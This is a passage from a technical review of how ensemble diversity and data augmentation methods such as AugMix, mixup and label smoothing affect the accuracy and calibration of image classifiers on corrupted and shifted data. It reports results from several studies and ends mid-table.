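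These results are for 20-layer ResNets. Both ensembles had four members, and the diversity column gives the disagreement rate divided by the error rate.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 68.2% | 1.178 | 0.064 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 72.6% | 0.971 | 0.059 | 1.177 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hyperparameter ensemble | 74.2% | 0.925 | 0.049 | 1.323 |
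| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 92.7% | 0.262 | 0.035 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 93.7% | 0.193 | 0.010 | 1.393 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hyperparameter ensemble | 94.0% | 0.192 | 0.012 | 1.451 |

On CIFAR-100, the more diverse ensemble was better on every measure, but on CIFAR-10 it was only slightly more accurate and no better calibrated. Diversity may not explain the whole calibration gain on CIFAR-100, because label smoothing changes confidence directly and the selection favoured combinations with a low NLL. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all the ensembles Wenzel and colleagues tested had similar average accuracy.

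In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) tried to make members rely on different parts of an image. During training, they added a small penalty for similarity between members' *saliency maps*, which mark the regions that most affect a network's prediction. They compared this method with an ordinary deep ensemble and with *adaptive diversity promoting* (ADP), an older method that makes members spread their probability differently over the wrong classes.

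Each ensemble had five members, and Dereka and colleagues applied temperature scaling before measuring calibration. The error ratio in the table is the number of times members make different mistakes divided by the number of times they make the same mistake.

| Clean data | Method | Error ratio | Average member error | Ensemble error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 23.12% | 19.05% | 3.78% |
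| CIFAR-100 | Saliency | 0.86 | 22.80% | 18.67% | 3.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | ADP | 1.78 | 25.13% | 18.82% | 3.73% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.09 | 25.41% | 24.84% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Saliency | 0.09 | 25.39% | 24.80% | 1.55% |
| ImageNet | ADP | 2.43 | 34.56% | 24.90% | 1.95% |

Increasing diversity can make members much less accurate. On ImageNet, ADP made members' mistakes far more varied but raised their error by 9 percentage points. The ensemble was no more accurate than the ordinary one and slightly worse calibrated.

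The saliency penalty did not weaken the members, and its benefit was clearest on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered ECE from 4.74% to 4.00%, a difference well above the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE was 4.67% without the penalty and 4.84% with it, a difference within that variation.

It is less clear that diversity caused the improvement on CIFAR-100-C. With the penalty, the members used more varied parts of the image, but their error ratio on clean images did not change. Dereka and colleagues did not measure this ratio on corrupted images, where the members may still have made more varied mistakes.

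### Can one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. The two had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes. Both also improved on a single ResNet for much the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

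Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and found that the ensembles did no better under shift than expected from their results on clean data. This held for accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, and also for ensembles that mixed architectures.

Calibration was harder to test, because a single network's ECE on clean data was a poor predictor of its ECE under shift. Abe and colleagues therefore used RMS calibration error instead. By this measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on clean data. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a practical choice, because training a single network to match one is not always easy.

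Other researchers have found the opposite for performance under shift. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on shifted data, although the two performed similarly on clean data. A later study that matched the number of training steps found the same. These findings suggest the small networks learned useful features that the large one missed, but they do not show whether the ensemble or the large network was better calibrated.

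A larger network can also be more accurate without being better calibrated. In Wenzel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a single Wide ResNet was 80.1% accurate and had an ECE of 0.062. The hyperparameter ensemble of smaller ResNets was 74.2% accurate but had a lower ECE of 0.049.

### When encouraging diversity does harm

The largest test of added diversity is *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023). They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, with four members each, or three on ImageNet. They tested four loss terms that could reward or penalise diversity. The small networks were LeNets and 8-layer ResNets, and the large ones included 18-layer ResNets, Wide ResNets and DenseNets.

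Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. Penalising diversity made 56% of 82 small-network ensembles worse, but 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty. On ImageNet, the strongest reward for diversity lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%.

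The main results are for accuracy on clean data. Abe and colleagues saw similar trends for ECE, NLL and the Brier score on clean data, and for accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. This is good evidence against forcing large networks to be more diverse, but it does not establish how doing so affects calibration on noisy or blurred images.

Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident on most images. Suppose two members each give the true class a probability of 0.99. They can differ only if at least one lowers this probability. If one drops to 0.79, the members' average NLL rises from 0.010 to 0.123. The diversity term subtracts only 0.006 from this average, so the ensemble's NLL rises from 0.010 to 0.117.

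Abe and colleagues found that when training rewarded diversity, most of the images on which the members' predictions became more diverse were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. Rewarding diversity therefore did more damage than it would have if it had affected only the images that the ensemble gets wrong. Two further results fit their explanation. Large networks that predict quantities instead of classes benefited from added diversity, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very high confidence, were harmed less.

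Diversity can also come from mixing architectures, which does not require weaker members. Abe and colleagues built 1,050 such ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, grouping networks of similar quality. Mixed ensembles had a slightly lower NLL than single-architecture ensembles with equally good members. But the best ensembles contained the best networks, whose predictions differed very little. This was also true on ImageNet-C and on CINIC-10, another shifted test set.

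Wenzel and colleagues' results agree. Varying the hyperparameters lowered the NLL of a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 from 0.971 to 0.925 with small ResNets, but only from 0.661 to 0.652 with Wide ResNets. Switching from small ResNets to Wide ResNets helped far more than adding diversity to either.

More diversity does not always help, even among ensembles of one design. *NeuroTrails* (2025) describes networks that share early layers and then branch into several heads, which act as the members. The most accurate version had a disagreement of 14.6, compared with 15.4 for a full ensemble and up to 16.0 for other versions.

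The best amount of diversity may also depend on whether accuracy or calibration matters more. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* introduces a setting that controls how far members rely on different internal features. Changing it in Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 traded accuracy against calibration. According to the paper, Abe and colleagues tested only methods that act directly on members' predictions, so their findings may not apply to diversity in features or weights.

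### What different augmentations would have to achieve

Giving each member a different augmentation avoids two of these problems. Every member still trains on all the images, unlike in bagging, and the loss does not reward members for differing on images they all classify correctly. But a severe augmentation can still weaken a member, and the ensemble's loss then rises unless the diversity term grows by more.

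For calibration under shift, it also matters which images the members disagree on. The invented set of noisy images in the previous section had three groups. All members were right on 50% of the images, all made the same mistake on 25%, and they disagreed on the remaining 25%. Suppose that a new training method makes members disagree on a further 10% of all images, with the same confidence (0.50) and accuracy (0.40) as in the existing group with disagreement:

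| Where the new disagreement comes from | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new disagreement | 0.825 | 0.60 | +0.225 |
| Images with a shared mistake | 0.785 | 0.64 | +0.145 |
| Images that all members got right | 0.780 | 0.54 | +0.240 |

Both changes add the same amount of disagreement and lower confidence by about the same amount. Making members disagree where they shared a mistake removes about a third of the overconfidence, but making them disagree where they were all correct increases it slightly, because accuracy falls more than confidence. Different augmentations can therefore improve calibration through diversity only if they make members disagree on shifted images they would otherwise all get wrong, without making them much less accurate.

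## How data augmentation changes the confidence of a single network

An augmentation can reduce a network's overconfidence on shifted images by raising its accuracy or lowering its confidence. Augmentations that leave the label unchanged mainly raise accuracy, while those that soften the label directly lower confidence on both clean and shifted images. Too much softening makes a single network underconfident.

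### Keeping the label or softening it

Flips, crops, rotations, AugMix and *adversarial training* all leave the label unchanged. Adversarial training makes small pixel changes that raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed image. With these methods, the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence in the true class rises. Mixup and label smoothing soften the label, so very high confidence increases the loss.

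An experiment by Rahaman and Thiery separates the two effects. They trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with no augmentation, with standard label-preserving augmentations such as rotations and shifts, or with those augmentations plus mixup. The last column is an estimate from accuracy and ECE, not a result they reported.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Inferred average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
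| No augmentation | 49.9% | 23.4% | about 73% |
| Standard augmentation | 63.7% | 20.7% | about 84% |
| Standard augmentation and mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% | 59% to 74% |

The estimates for the first two rows assume that nearly all bins are overconfident. The range in the last row allows for either direction.

Standard augmentation raised accuracy by 14 points but lowered ECE by less than 3, because the network also became about 11 points more confident. Mixup raised accuracy by less than 3 points, and most of its effect on ECE came from lowering confidence by at least 10 points. Augmentation that leaves labels unchanged therefore improves calibration under shift only if it raises accuracy on shifted images more than it raises confidence.

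### AugMix step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to give a network many varied versions of each training image without making them unrealistic. It draws on nine simple operations. Five are geometric, such as rotating or shifting the image, and four change its colours, such as *posterize*, which reduces the number of colour levels. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Pick one to three operations at random and apply them one after another. This sequence is a *chain*. The severity of each operation is also random, so a rotation may be 2° or −15°.
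2. Build three chains in this way, each starting from the original image, and blend the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the mixture with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered version.
5. Run the network on the original and both altered versions, and add a penalty to the loss if the three predictions differ.

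Suppose the three chains get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original gets a weight of 0.4 in the final blend. The new image is then 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. Applying many operations in a row can distort an image beyond recognition, but blending keeps the new image close to the original.

The loss is

loss = −log p(true class | original) + λ × JSD(p_original, p₁, p₂),

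where p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the altered versions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The JSD is the same divergence that measured disagreement between ensemble members in earlier sections. Here it compares one network's predictions on three versions of an image, and training pushes it down. With two classes, if the network gives the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the JSD is 0.059. If the last probability drops to 0.3, the JSD rises to 0.191.

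AugMix's penalty does not involve the label, so it is zero if the network is equally confident in the same wrong class on all three versions of an image. It discourages predictions that differ between versions, but not high confidence itself. Stickland and Murray later modified AugMix to give each ensemble member its own augmentation severity.

### AugMix on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with other methods on four network designs. *AutoAugment*, one of the alternatives, searches for combinations of operations that work well on a given task. These are averages over the four designs, with RMS calibration error as the measure of calibration:

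| Training | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10-C | RMS error, CIFAR-10 | RMS error, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

AugMix cut the error rate on corrupted images by 16.5 points and the calibration error by 14.5. That gain in accuracy is large enough to account for most of the improvement in calibration. Mixup cut the error rate by only 5.5 points but the calibration error by 11.6, so it must also have lowered confidence. On clean images, Mixup hardly changed accuracy but more than doubled the calibration error.

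Adversarial training does not fit the division neatly, because it keeps the label but still halved the calibration error on corrupted images, while barely improving accuracy on them. This is probably because the network cannot fit adversarial images with large margins, so its confidence stays lower. Adversarial training also tripled the error rate on clean images.

To find out which steps of AugMix matter, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with parts of the procedure left out:

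| Training | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Error, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations, no blending or penalty | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Random operations and blending | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random variety alone produced more than half of the gain on both test sets. Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. This comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show which steps improved calibration.

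On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the clean error of a 50-layer ResNet from 23.9% to 22.4% and its mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues also combined AugMix with a deep ensemble. As corruption severity increased on ImageNet-C, the combination's error rate rose, but its RMS calibration error stayed roughly constant.

Wen and colleagues give figures for deep ensembles of four Wide ResNets:

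| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.7% | 0.8% | 76.8% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 97.4% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 82.7% | 2.1% | 54.1% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AugMix | 84.2% | 5.1% | 68.2% | 6.7% |

AugMix at least halved the ensembles' ECE on both corrupted sets and again greatly improved their accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100, however, it more than doubled their ECE.

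### Mixup and label smoothing

The method comes from *mixup* (2017) and blends two training images and their labels in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. (This λ is not the penalty strength in AugMix.) With λ = 0.7, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in a cat picture and 100 in a dog picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. If the network gives cat a probability p and dog the rest, the loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.611, and rises to 0.765 at p = 0.9 and 1.389 at p = 0.99.

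Training draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how strongly images mix. A small α mostly gives values of λ near 0 or 1, which leave one image almost unchanged, while α = 1 makes all values equally likely. The larger of the two images' shares averages 0.90 at α = 0.2, 0.84 at α = 0.4 and 0.75 at α = 1.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study how this affects calibration. Their results for an 18-layer ResNet on clean images include:

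| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

The weaker mixup setting (α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100) improved calibration, but α = 1 made it much worse because the network became underconfident. Label smoothing at this strength probably also made the network underconfident on CIFAR-10. It sets the target for the true class at about 0.9, so a network that matches its targets has about 90% confidence, which is too low if it is right 95.5% of the time.

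Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether mixup's calibration benefit came from the blended images or the blended labels. They mixed images as before but gave each blend the label of the image with the larger share. This did not produce the same benefit, which suggests that the blended labels are an important cause.

In an unusually long run of 1,000 passes through the data, ordinary training drove the training loss to zero, but mixup did not, and its ECE showed no upward trend. As random noise in the test images increased, the mixup network's confidence declined gradually, much as its accuracy did. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first and then rose again as the images moved further from the training data.

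### Objections to mixup

Later results on clean images are mixed. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that mixup does not ensure calibrated predictions. *Co-Mixup* (2021) reports that mixup lowered ECE from 5.9% to 1.2% on ImageNet but raised it from 3.9% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100, and that the mixup networks tended to be underconfident.

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) offers a partial explanation. It proves that, in a simplified model, mixup improves calibration when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of training examples, and can worsen it when there are far fewer parameters. But image networks usually have many more parameters than training images, so this condition alone cannot explain the failures on CIFAR-100. The strength of the mixing and the network's initial overconfidence also matter.

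A more serious objection to mixup is that its calibration advantage can disappear after recalibration. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared mixup with ordinary training on four image collections, using four sizes of ResNet and three values of α. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of the comparisons before temperature scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% afterwards. For a 152-layer ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, mixup with α = 1 lowered ECE from 21.6% to 5.9%, but after temperature scaling ordinary training had an ECE of 1.3% and mixup 2.0%.

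Their explanation starts by splitting mixup into two parts. One part pulls every image and label towards the average of the training set, and the other adds random variation that averages to zero. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the average target for the true class is

0.1 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.775,

and each other class gets 0.025. These are the targets of label smoothing with ε = 0.25. At α = 0.2, the same calculation gives ε = 0.10.

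Wang and colleagues trained networks with variants of mixup. The two variants with soft labels had much larger calibration errors after temperature scaling than the two with ordinary labels. However, the variants with ordinary labels were less accurate than full mixup. Soft labels thus reduce overconfidence during training but limit how much recalibration can improve the network.

These comparisons used clean test images, on which temperature scaling works best, so they do not show that mixup is worse on noisy images when the temperature is fitted on clean ones. In the Tiny-ImageNet example, mixup's disadvantage after scaling was 0.7 percentage points, far less than its improvement before scaling, so mixup may still suit someone who cannot recalibrate.

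Temperature scaling also has limits on clean data. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) considers data in which similar inputs can belong to different classes. On such data, a network that fits every training label gives a confidence near 1 almost everywhere, and a single temperature can correct this only by pushing its predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes. The paper shows that mixup can produce good calibration in these cases. Standard image benchmarks contain few ambiguous pictures, which may be why temperature scaling works well on them.

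Researchers have tried to keep mixup's accuracy without its cost for calibration. One approach that *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) describes is to use mixup as an additional loss term. Wang and colleagues mix each pair of images twice in different proportions and use the two outputs to recover an approximate output for each original image. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3 in the first blend and the reverse in the second, the output for the first image is

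(0.7 × first output − 0.3 × second output) / 0.4,

assuming that outputs blend in the same proportions as images. The network can then train on ordinary labels, and in their tests it was both more accurate and better calibrated than with mixup.

Ordinary datasets do not record how uncertain each label should be, so *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) generates synthetic training images with a range of known confidence levels. Blending a cat photo into another image at 70% does not necessarily produce an image that should be labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.7.

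### Why training on one alteration can help with another

AugMix lowers the error on noisy and blurred images even though it uses no noise or blur. One reason is that different operations can have similar visible effects. Overlaid copies of an image resemble motion blur, and Mintun and colleagues found that *solarize*, a colour operation, resembles impulse noise because both put bright pixels into the image. Including such an operation brought the training images much closer to the corruption it resembled, but had little effect on their distance from other corruptions.

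Another possible reason is that AugMix makes networks less dependent on very fine patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues added regular wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network withstood coarse waves, but fine ones pushed its error above 80%. The AugMix network was far more robust to medium and fine waves. Pixel noise consists largely of fine patterns, so this robustness may help with noise that doesn't resemble any of the training operations.

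Training a network on one kind of alteration does not necessarily help it with similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on other kinds, or on the same kind with different settings. Networks trained on only a few fixed alterations tend to memorise them, which is why AugMix randomises many of its steps.

The gains also shrink when the test corruptions look unlike the training alterations. Mintun and colleagues showed this with their new corruptions for CIFAR-10, described earlier, and made a matching set for ImageNet. AugMix lowered the error of a 50-layer ResNet by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C, from 58.1% to 49.2%, but by only 5.3 points on the new set. Its effect varied greatly between corruptions:

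| New ImageNet corruption | Standard error | AugMix error |
|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| All ten corruptions | 57.7% | 52.4% |

Half of the average gain came from blue noise. Without blue noise and a checkerboard pattern, AugMix would have improved the average by only 3.1 points. An average over a fixed set of corruptions therefore poorly predicts the benefit on a new corruption.

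Mintun and colleagues found that methods with a broader range of augmentations generally transferred better to unfamiliar corruptions. Adding many augmentations unlike the test corruption did little harm, much less than the benefit from a few that resembled it. These results concern accuracy, but if label-preserving augmentation does not improve accuracy on an unfamiliar corruption, there is little reason to expect it to improve calibration.

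### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

Natural shifts are a harder test because they often change more than an image's superficial appearance. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* reports that AugMix calibrated well on corrupted CIFAR images but poorly on natural shifts from WILDS, which include new hospitals and camera locations. The paper proposes a competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful, but its finding fits the evidence that the benefit of an augmentation under a given shift depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

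Softening labels does not require the training images to resemble the test images. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks for eight tasks with natural shifts and compared several losses, including label smoothing with ε = 0.05 and *entropy regularisation*, which penalises low-entropy predictions and so also discourages high confidence.

Without recalibration, combining the two techniques gave networks trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, the ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Accuracy was similar with all the losses, so the improvement came from lower confidence. The combination often made calibration on clean data worse, as expected of a method that lowers confidence everywhere. After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than ordinary training.

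The pattern was much the same for networks that Roschewitz and colleagues adapted from large pretrained models, such as CLIP and DINOv2. Without recalibration, the combination was best calibrated under shift on six of the eight tasks, though again often with worse calibration on clean data. Pretraining helped more reliably. The adapted networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when a strong recalibration method was applied to the latter, and a separate test showed that this was due to pretraining rather than network size. The study did not compare mixup or AugMix, so it does not show how much either would help a pretrained network.

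## Training each member with a different augmentation

An ensemble whose members train on different augmentations should, in theory, make fewer shared mistakes and be less overconfident on shifted data. Stickland and Murray tested this on corrupted images by training each member with a different severity of AugMix augmentation. Varying the severity improved calibration in every comparison, but using AugMix at all improved it far more.

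The argument for different augmentations has four premises:

1. Members are overconfident on shifted data.
2. Disagreement between members lowers the ensemble's confidence.
3. Different augmentations make members disagree more on shifted inputs.
4. Members lose little accuracy by training on these augmentations.

If all four hold, the ensemble should be less overconfident than one whose members all train on the same augmentation.

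### Overconfidence and disagreement

Ordinary networks are usually overconfident under shift, but augmentation can remove much of the overconfidence before the members' predictions are averaged. In Stickland and Murray's tests, a single network had an ECE of 13.5% on CIFAR-10-C with standard training and 5.36% with AugMix. An ensemble of AugMix networks has less overconfidence to correct, so extra disagreement among its members can't improve calibration as much.

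Disagreement about the class always lowers the ensemble's confidence, and it helps calibration most where members would otherwise make the same mistake. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* suggests that accuracy should improve too. When two networks were trained very differently and only one was right, that one tended to be more confident, so averaging their predictions often gave the right answer. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights did not show this pattern.

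### Do different augmentations increase disagreement?

The evidence for this premise is mostly indirect. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* found that networks shared fewer mistakes when their training was less similar, but its 51 networks with different training settings varied in dropout, learning rate and weight decay, not in augmentation.

Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *ST-LoRA*, measured disagreement with and without augmentation on photographs of sweet peppers. They used *snapshot ensembles*, whose members are copies of one network saved at different points in a single training run. In one version, training changed the whole network. The other, ST-LoRA, kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to them. The results are for pixels that show peppers, in clean test images:

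| Ensemble | Augmentation | Disagreement rate | JSD | Members' average entropy | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | No | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.174 | 0.230 |
| Whole network | Yes | 0.136 | 0.074 | 0.440 | 0.514 |
| ST-LoRA | No | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.263 | 0.311 |
| ST-LoRA | Yes | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.446 | 0.525 |

Augmentation raised the disagreement rate by about half in both ensembles, but the JSD accounts for only 6% of the rise in ensemble entropy for the whole network and 15% for ST-LoRA. The rest came from members becoming less certain individually, which would also happen in a single network.

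All members in this test drew from the same random mix of alterations, so disagreement increased without a separate augmentation for each member. The results also don't cover shifted images, where the effect could differ.

An augmentation can reduce disagreement between members by making them more accurate. In Stickland and Murray's experiments, AugMix cut a single network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.5% to 13.2%. Two networks with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes would disagree on 45% of images at the higher error rate and 24% at the lower one. A fair test of diversity therefore has to compare ensembles whose members are about equally accurate.

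Sharing weights also limits disagreement between members. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) reported less disagreement between its members than between separately trained networks. Gillis and Trappenberg add that training signals common to all members overwhelm the small differences in their weights.

This may also mean that such ensembles can gain more from added diversity. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) found that rewarding differences between members improved robustness and calibration more when the members shared more of their weights. It also proposed rewarding differences on out-of-distribution images instead of ordinary training images, which improved calibration under shift. That result supports training members to differ on unfamiliar inputs in particular.

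### Do members stay accurate?

Moderate augmentation often costs little accuracy on clean data and greatly improves it under shift. Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, trained networks to label every pixel in scenes from a computer game, then tested them on real street photographs:

| Training | Pixel accuracy, game | Pixel accuracy, real streets | ECE, real streets |
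|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.6% | 60.1% | 23.4% |
| Random colour changes | 96.4% | 83.7% | 6.5% |
| Images redrawn in the style of paintings | 95.9% | 83.9% | 5.1% |

Stickland and Murray's single networks followed the same pattern. AugMix raised their error on clean CIFAR-100 from 21.0% to 22.4% but lowered it on CIFAR-100-C from 50.1% to 37.8%.

The severity of the augmentation matters, since strong adversarial training can greatly increase errors on clean images. A less accurate member can still improve the ensemble if its mistakes differ enough from those of the other members. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* combined an ImageNet network that was 82.9% accurate with others that were at most 77.4% accurate, and the ensemble reached 86.7%. But these networks differed in much more than augmentation, and the comparison measured accuracy rather than calibration.

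### How Stickland and Murray trained the ensemble

Separate networks would have multiplied the cost of training, so Stickland and Murray used a BatchEnsemble with four members. In each layer, member i has the weights

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ),

where all members share the matrix W, the vectors rᵢ and sᵢ belong to member i, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose that the rows of W are (2, 1) and (4, 3), and that a member has r = (1, 0.5) and s = (1.2, 0.9). The rows of its own matrix are then (2.4, 0.9) and (2.4, 1.35). The computer does not need to build this matrix. It can multiply the layer's input by s, apply W, and multiply the result by r.

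Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images, with the usual random flips and crops.
2. Make four copies of the batch, one for each member.
3. Alter each copy at the severity assigned to its member.
4. Run each copy through its member's weights, then update the shared matrices and the members' vectors.

Stickland and Murray tried three kinds of augmentation. The first was a simplified AugMix that kept the random chains of operations but left out the penalty for differing predictions, which would have required two or three versions of each image in an already enlarged batch.

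They also made small adversarial changes to the pixels, using the formula

x_adv = x + (m / E(m)) × u × s × sign(∇L(x, y)).

The last factor gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss L. The severity s, which is unrelated to the vector sᵢ above, is fixed for each member. The factor u is a random number between 0 and 1. The switch m is 1 with probability 0.875 and 0 otherwise, so 12.5% of images stay unaltered. Dividing by the average of m, E(m) = 0.875, keeps the average change the same as if every image were altered. With s = 0.1, u = 0.5 and m = 1, each pixel value moves up or down by 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.875 ≈ 0.057.

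Finally, they used *stochastic depth*, which randomly skips parts of the network during training. This alters the network instead of the image, but its severity can also differ for each member.

For each alteration, they compared an ensemble with different severities and one in which all members trained alike:

| Alteration | Different severities | Control |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 for every member |
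| Adversarial changes | 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 | the same four values, reshuffled among members before each update |
| Stochastic depth | skipping probability of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.075 for every member |

Members in the AugMix control were still trained on different versions of each image, because AugMix chooses its operations at random. The comparison therefore tests the effect of different severities, not of different versions. It doesn't test different kinds of augmentation, since every member used the same set of operations.

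Stickland and Murray used a ResNeXt-29, a 29-layer variant of the ResNet with 32 parallel paths in each block. They trained the ensembles for 250 passes through the data and single networks for 200. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve, and weight decay was 0.0005. The members' vectors started at random values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For most comparisons, Stickland and Murray held back 5,000 training images to measure performance on clean data.

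### Results on corrupted images

Different severities gave a lower ECE than the control for every alteration on both corrupted test sets. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the tables are clear.)

| Alteration | CIFAR-10-C, control | CIFAR-10-C, different severities | CIFAR-100-C, control | CIFAR-100-C, different severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 4.39% | 4.30% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
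| Adversarial changes | 14.3% | 13.2% | 19.9% | 18.9% |
| Stochastic depth | 15.6% | 14.2% | 28.7% | 24.7% |

RMS calibration error also fell in all six comparisons. The ensembles' error rates differed by at most 0.3 percentage points and showed no clear trend, so the larger improvements in ECE must have come mostly from changes in confidence. This fits the idea that disagreement between members lowers the ensemble's confidence, but lower confidence within each member would have the same effect.

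The gains are less impressive compared with a plain BatchEnsemble with none of these alterations, which had an ECE of 13.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 19.9% on CIFAR-100-C. Stochastic depth made calibration worse than this on both sets, and varying its severity only partly offset the increase in error. With adversarial changes, the ensemble with different severities matched the plain one on CIFAR-10-C and had an ECE 1 point lower on CIFAR-100-C.

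Only AugMix produced a large improvement, and nearly all of it was already present when every member trained at the same severity:

| Classifier | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 13.5% | 19.9% |
| Plain BatchEnsemble | 13.2% | 19.9% |
| Single network with AugMix | 5.36% | 15.7% |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix, same severity | 4.39% | 10.7% |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix, different severities | 4.30% | 10.2% |

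AugMix at a single severity lowered ECE by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100-C compared with plain BatchEnsemble. Varying the severity lowered it by a further 0.09 and 0.5 points. Single-severity AugMix thus accounts for about 99% of the total reduction on CIFAR-10-C and 95% on CIFAR-100-C.

BatchEnsemble made no difference to ECE on CIFAR-100-C without AugMix, but with AugMix it lowered ECE by 5 points compared with a single network. Averaging may explain the improvement, but so may the training, because the ensemble's shared weights also trained for longer and on four altered copies of every image at each step. Stickland and Murray did not separate these effects, and a single network with the same amount of augmented training might have achieved some of the same improvement.

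### Clean images and unaltered training images

On clean data, the effect of different severities was less consistent:

| Alteration | CIFAR-10, control | CIFAR-10, different severities | CIFAR-100, control | CIFAR-100, different severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
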